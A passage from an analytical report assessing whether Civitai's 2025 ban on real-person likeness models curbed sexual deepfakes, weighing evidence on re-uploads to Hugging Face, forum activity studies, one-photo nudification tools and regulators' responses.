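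Renaming a file does not change its hash, so a generic name hides a model from people browsing the site but not from a host that compares hashes. Hugging Face could have checked the researchers' list against its own files. It did not respond to 404 Media's requests for comment or to questions about whether it planned to moderate the models.

Five thousand out of 50,000 is 10%, a rough figure because both numbers are rounded minimums. The share of deleted models that survived is almost certainly higher. The reporter could find only copies that the archivists had listed, on one host, while the archivists were still uploading, and could not find copies on other sites, in private chat groups or on people's hard drives.

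Most of the deleted models probably still exist. The "Celebrity" models that Hawkins and colleagues counted had been downloaded an average of about 430 times each. Civitai cannot recall those copies, and anyone who has one can upload the model again. The number of surviving models therefore matters less than the number a stranger can still find and download. In July 2025 a stranger could find and download at least 5,000, and Hugging Face had become a much larger source of likeness models than the 197 in the earlier hand-labelled sample would suggest, even allowing for how much that sample left out.

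### Hugging Face's rules and response

The re-uploads may not have broken Hugging Face's rules. Hawkins and colleagues quote a rule against content published without the consent of the people represented, which seems to cover nearly every likeness model. But 404 Media found no explicit ban on such models when it read the policy in July 2025. The consent clause it quoted covers only sexual content "created without explicit consent". ConductAtlas, a service that tracks platforms' terms, recorded the same clause in May 2026. Senator Maggie Hassan also quoted it in a July 2026 letter to Hugging Face's chief executive, posted on the website of Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026).

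As worded, Hugging Face's policy still has the gap between images and models that Civitai closed in May 2025. There is some case for caution about closing it, since two of the re-uploads that 404 Media found depicted Vladimir Putin and people might reasonably want those for satire, but they were exceptions.

Hugging Face also had grounds to act without a new rule. Its *Announcing our new Community Policy* said the policy was meant to address consent in "how people's identities and expressions are represented". The company reserves the right to moderate content outside its listed categories if AI developments create new risks, according to ConductAtlas' *Discretionary ML-Related Content Moderation*. GitHub, a site for sharing software, has a clearer rule that prohibits projects designed for making sexually explicit media of people without their consent, and it considers how a project is configured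 and marketed. That would cover a tool as well as its output, although someone would still have to determine the purpose of a file with an uninformative name such as "Test model".

Hugging Face eventually replied to a second publication, Transformer, a news site covering AI. In Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, published about a week after 404 Media's article, the company's head of communications said that its team was "always working on identifying content that goes against our guidelines" and asked people to report violations. Transformer had sent the company the addresses of the models in the article. Hugging Face removed some and left others up, including a video model whose description referred to a film an actress had made at 15.

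Much of the material appeared to come from a few accounts. Hugging Face had not banned any of the accounts that Transformer reviewed, and Transformer soon found that the same users had uploaded many more models clearly intended for sexual deepfakes. Failing to ban these users was a poor response even for a host that relies on reports, because the reports had already identified the accounts responsible.

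At least one model Transformer found predated the ban. It was made to produce sexual images of a teenage-looking likeness of an actress, and it had been on Hugging Face for almost five months, so it dated from around the end of February. Hugging Face's moderation was already weak before Civitai changed its policy.

### Activity on forums after the ban

If the ban had only moved the models, people who make NCII should have carried on much as before. This can be tested with data that Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) collected from three sites between November 2024 and September 2025 for *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*. They counted weekly posts in the sections where people shared or requested synthetic NCII. For each section, they built a comparison from other pornographic sections of the same site, weighted so that their combined activity closely matched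 that section's until late April. They used any later gap between the two to estimate what had changed.

They were studying two other events. The House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on 28 April, and a week later MrDeepfakes, a large site for sexual deepfakes, shut down. Afterwards, one forum's deepfake section received 737 more posts a week than the comparison predicted, and a board for sexual requests on 4chan, an anonymous and lightly moderated discussion site, received about 3,300 more.

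Civitai's ban came 17 days after MrDeepfakes closed, so the study cannot separate the effects of the two events. People leaving MrDeepfakes would have raised activity on other sites even if the ban was making models harder to get. The rise on the first forum had also begun in mid-March, before either event. On the third site, posts tagged as showing celebrities fell about 65 a week below the comparison, which might reflect a shortage of celebrity models. But that fall could easily be due to chance, and users may have just stopped using the tag. The study is good evidence against a large overall drop in activity on these sites, but weak evidence about anything more specific to Civitai.

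Medeiros and colleagues looked more directly at the tools people were using. They analysed 282,154 comments posted between 9 June and 21 November 2025 in a recurring thread on another 4chan board, and found that mentions of LoRAs, models, guides and similar resources rose briefly in July and August. They suggest the rise reflects "possible displacement" from Civitai.

The researchers' data begin more than two weeks after the ban, so it's unclear whether July was unusually busy or June unusually quiet. The June data also cover only 22 days, so July would have about 40% more mentions at the same daily rate, unless they adjusted for this. But the missing days don't explain why mentions fell again after August. A short burst of activity could come from people replacing models they had lost, but also from a popular new tool or a wave of newcomers.

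### What the 63% figure means

The strongest evidence that deleted models remained in use is *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026), a study from Germany's CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security. Cui, Wu and Zhang collected 80,366 posts over 41 days between January and March 2026 from the same 4chan board for sexual requests that Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro had studied. They gathered 4,216 working links to models from the posts and from guides shared there. Publishers had explicitly described 1,451 of these models as sexual, and 864 of those were LoRAs of particular people.

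A single public archive accounted for 98.7% of the sexual models. Nearly all the models shared through it had first appeared on Civitai or Hugging Face, and 63.0% had been deleted from their original host at least once but were still available at another address.

The researchers started from links that still worked and found that 63% of the models had once been deleted. This doesn't show what share of deleted models survived, because a model that had vanished completely could not appear in their sample. If people on the board shared 100 working models and 63 had once been deleted, the result would be 63% whether the original hosts had deleted 100 models in total or 100,000. Finding a survival rate would require starting with a list of deleted models and looking for copies, as 404 Media did.

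The figure also isn't specific to the ban on real people. About 40% of the sexual models in the sample were not LoRAs of a particular person, and some of the deletions may have happened on Hugging Face or before May 2025. If the percentage applies to all the sexual models that came through the archive, it represents roughly 900 files, compared with the 50,000 that Civitai deleted. But people were still sharing these files at least eight months after the ban, so they probably matter more than most of the models that disappeared.

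Cui and colleagues conclude that hosts should concentrate on stopping harmful models before publication, because removing them later is difficult. That seems right, but they also found that almost every link depends on one archive, so closing it would break most of the links at once. Someone could build another, as the archivists did after Civitai's ban, but only if they had kept the files and a record of what each one was.

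### Whether harder searching deters casual users

A defender of the ban can accept all this and reply that re-uploads were still hard for most people to get. They had to know that an index existed and trust a file with a meaningless name, and many people with only a passing interest would presumably give up.

Some direct evidence supports this. In July 2025 a 4chan user complained that since Civitai's ban "we had to make private new ones", as Medeiros and colleagues paraphrase it, and could not find LoRAs for two celebrities. The guides shared in that thread led to 156 LoRAs, depicting 141 women, which was far less choice than Civitai had offered. Many of the guides had disappeared by the time the researchers finished their paper.

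However, Transformer's reporters wrote that finding the material on Hugging Face "was not difficult". Once someone posts a link to the archive on a forum, other users no longer need to search for it. Medeiros and colleagues also found that experienced users taught newcomers. Of the 71 named accounts that moved from other activity to posting generated images, 40 had previously interacted with someone who shared tools or instructions.

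A casual user may not need a model. On the board that Cui and colleagues studied, people posted 16,876 requests for sexual images, often with a photograph attached, and waited for someone else to make them. Just 61 named accounts produced about a fifth of all the synthetic NCII in the study, and one of them posted 780 items. Making models harder to find affects these users only if it stops the people who make the images for them, who are the most likely to know about the archive or to have kept their own copies.

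Even so, most requests went unanswered. Cui and colleagues matched 22.6% of them to a response, and Medeiros and colleagues counted 3.7% as fulfilled in the thread they studied. The two rates are not comparable, because the first team looked for the same face anywhere in a thread and the second looked for a direct reply containing an image or a tool. Neither team knows the rate before the ban, so suppliers may always have ignored most requests.

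Forum studies are also poor at detecting deterrence. Someone who looked for a model on Civitai, found nothing and lost interest would never appear in the data, while people who kept looking would appear repeatedly. The reply about casual users is therefore plausible for people who had only browsed Civitai, but much weaker for anyone who had already found one of these forums.

### Methods that need only one photograph

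Even a ban that eliminated likeness models might have protected few people if those making NCII no longer needed such models. Cui and colleagues found that 55.8% of the synthetic NCII on the board depicted people who were not celebrities, counting influencers with more than 10,000 followers as celebrities. Non-celebrities also accounted for about three-quarters of requests.

The researchers contrast their figure of 55.8% with 4.7% in earlier work, but the two are a poor measure of change over time because much of that work concerned MrDeepfakes, which allowed only celebrities, while the 4chan board accepted anyone. The 55.8% is also uncertain because it depends on Google's Gemini model, which classified people as celebrities or non-celebrities and was right 88% of the time on a test set of 100 images. If most of the errors were celebrities it had failed to recognise, the true share could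 be below half. However, the researchers counted images and videos, not people. Celebrities appeared about four times each on average, and most other people probably appeared less often, so non-celebrities likely make up a larger share of the people targeted than of the images and videos.

Likeness models were never well suited to targeting private people, because training a LoRA takes around 20 clear photographs, which are easy to find for an actor but often harder to find for a classmate. Some image editors and video generators need only one ordinary photograph, and the same tool works for any victim.

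About a third of the NCII that Cui and colleagues found was video. Alibaba's Wan generators had produced two-thirds of those clips, and their share differed fairly little between celebrities and other people. But SDXL, a version of Stable Diffusion that many likeness LoRAs are built for, produced 36.4% of the fully synthetic still images of celebrities and 18.2% of those of other people. The researchers attribute this difference to the supply of celebrity LoRAs. If they are right, likeness models still contributed to NCII of celebrities in early 2026, and banning those models could still help them somewhat.

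This change was under way well before the ban. According to Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year*, an internet connection and a single photograph were already enough to generate a nonconsensual nude in 2023. The ban may have pushed some users towards these methods, but it can't have been the main reason they spread.

By 2026 Hugging Face was running tools of this kind as well as storing models. Its Spaces feature lets developers publish free applications that work in a web browser. In *Unmoderated by Design*, a report for the watchdog AI Forensics, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) tested the models behind nine prominent image-editing Spaces with a picture of an AI-generated person. Seven returned an undressed version after one simple request. They also had a language model read the source code of popular Spaces that produced images or video. It found checks on the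 output in only 3% of them and on users' requests or uploaded pictures in none.

Bouchaud and Semenzin studied what people wanted from such tools by setting up image-editing Spaces that recorded requests and always returned an error. In a week they collected 1,081 different submissions, 73% of them sexual. Most of the sexual requests sought to undress or sexualise the person in the uploaded picture, nearly always a woman, and 6.7% targeted a minor. Only 3.6% of all requests involved a recognisable person.

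The last figure fits the CISPA finding that most demand concerns people who are not famous, although some of the pictures may have been AI-generated. The 73% may be too high, though Bouchaud and Semenzin call it a lower bound because they had not advertised their Spaces as sexual. People whose requests other services refuse may be especially likely to try an unfamiliar tool, and someone who received an error might reword the request and send it again. The researchers recorded no account details, so they could not tell how many people were involved. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that three-quarters of image editing on Hugging Face is sexual, but it does show that users readily bring such requests there.

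According to Hassan's letter, Hugging Face acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards some developers had adopted and said it could not technically filter prompts or scan outputs across the whole platform. On 5 August AI Forensics described a prototype that automatically tests whether a Space can produce NCII. The prototype suggests a workable alternative, though it does not quite refute the company's claim, because testing an application differs from monitoring everything its users do.

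Officials also responded to the findings. Hassan asked the company how many such tools it had identified and removed, with answers due by 20 August. France's children's commissioner, Sarah El Haïry, referred the matter to the European Commission, the French media regulator and the police service for reporting illegal content (Loupia, 2026, *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*). The EU's ban on nudification systems is a better fit for a working Space than for a LoRA. It should also be easier to enforce against Spaces, because Hugging Face can switch off a Space that runs on its servers for every user at once.
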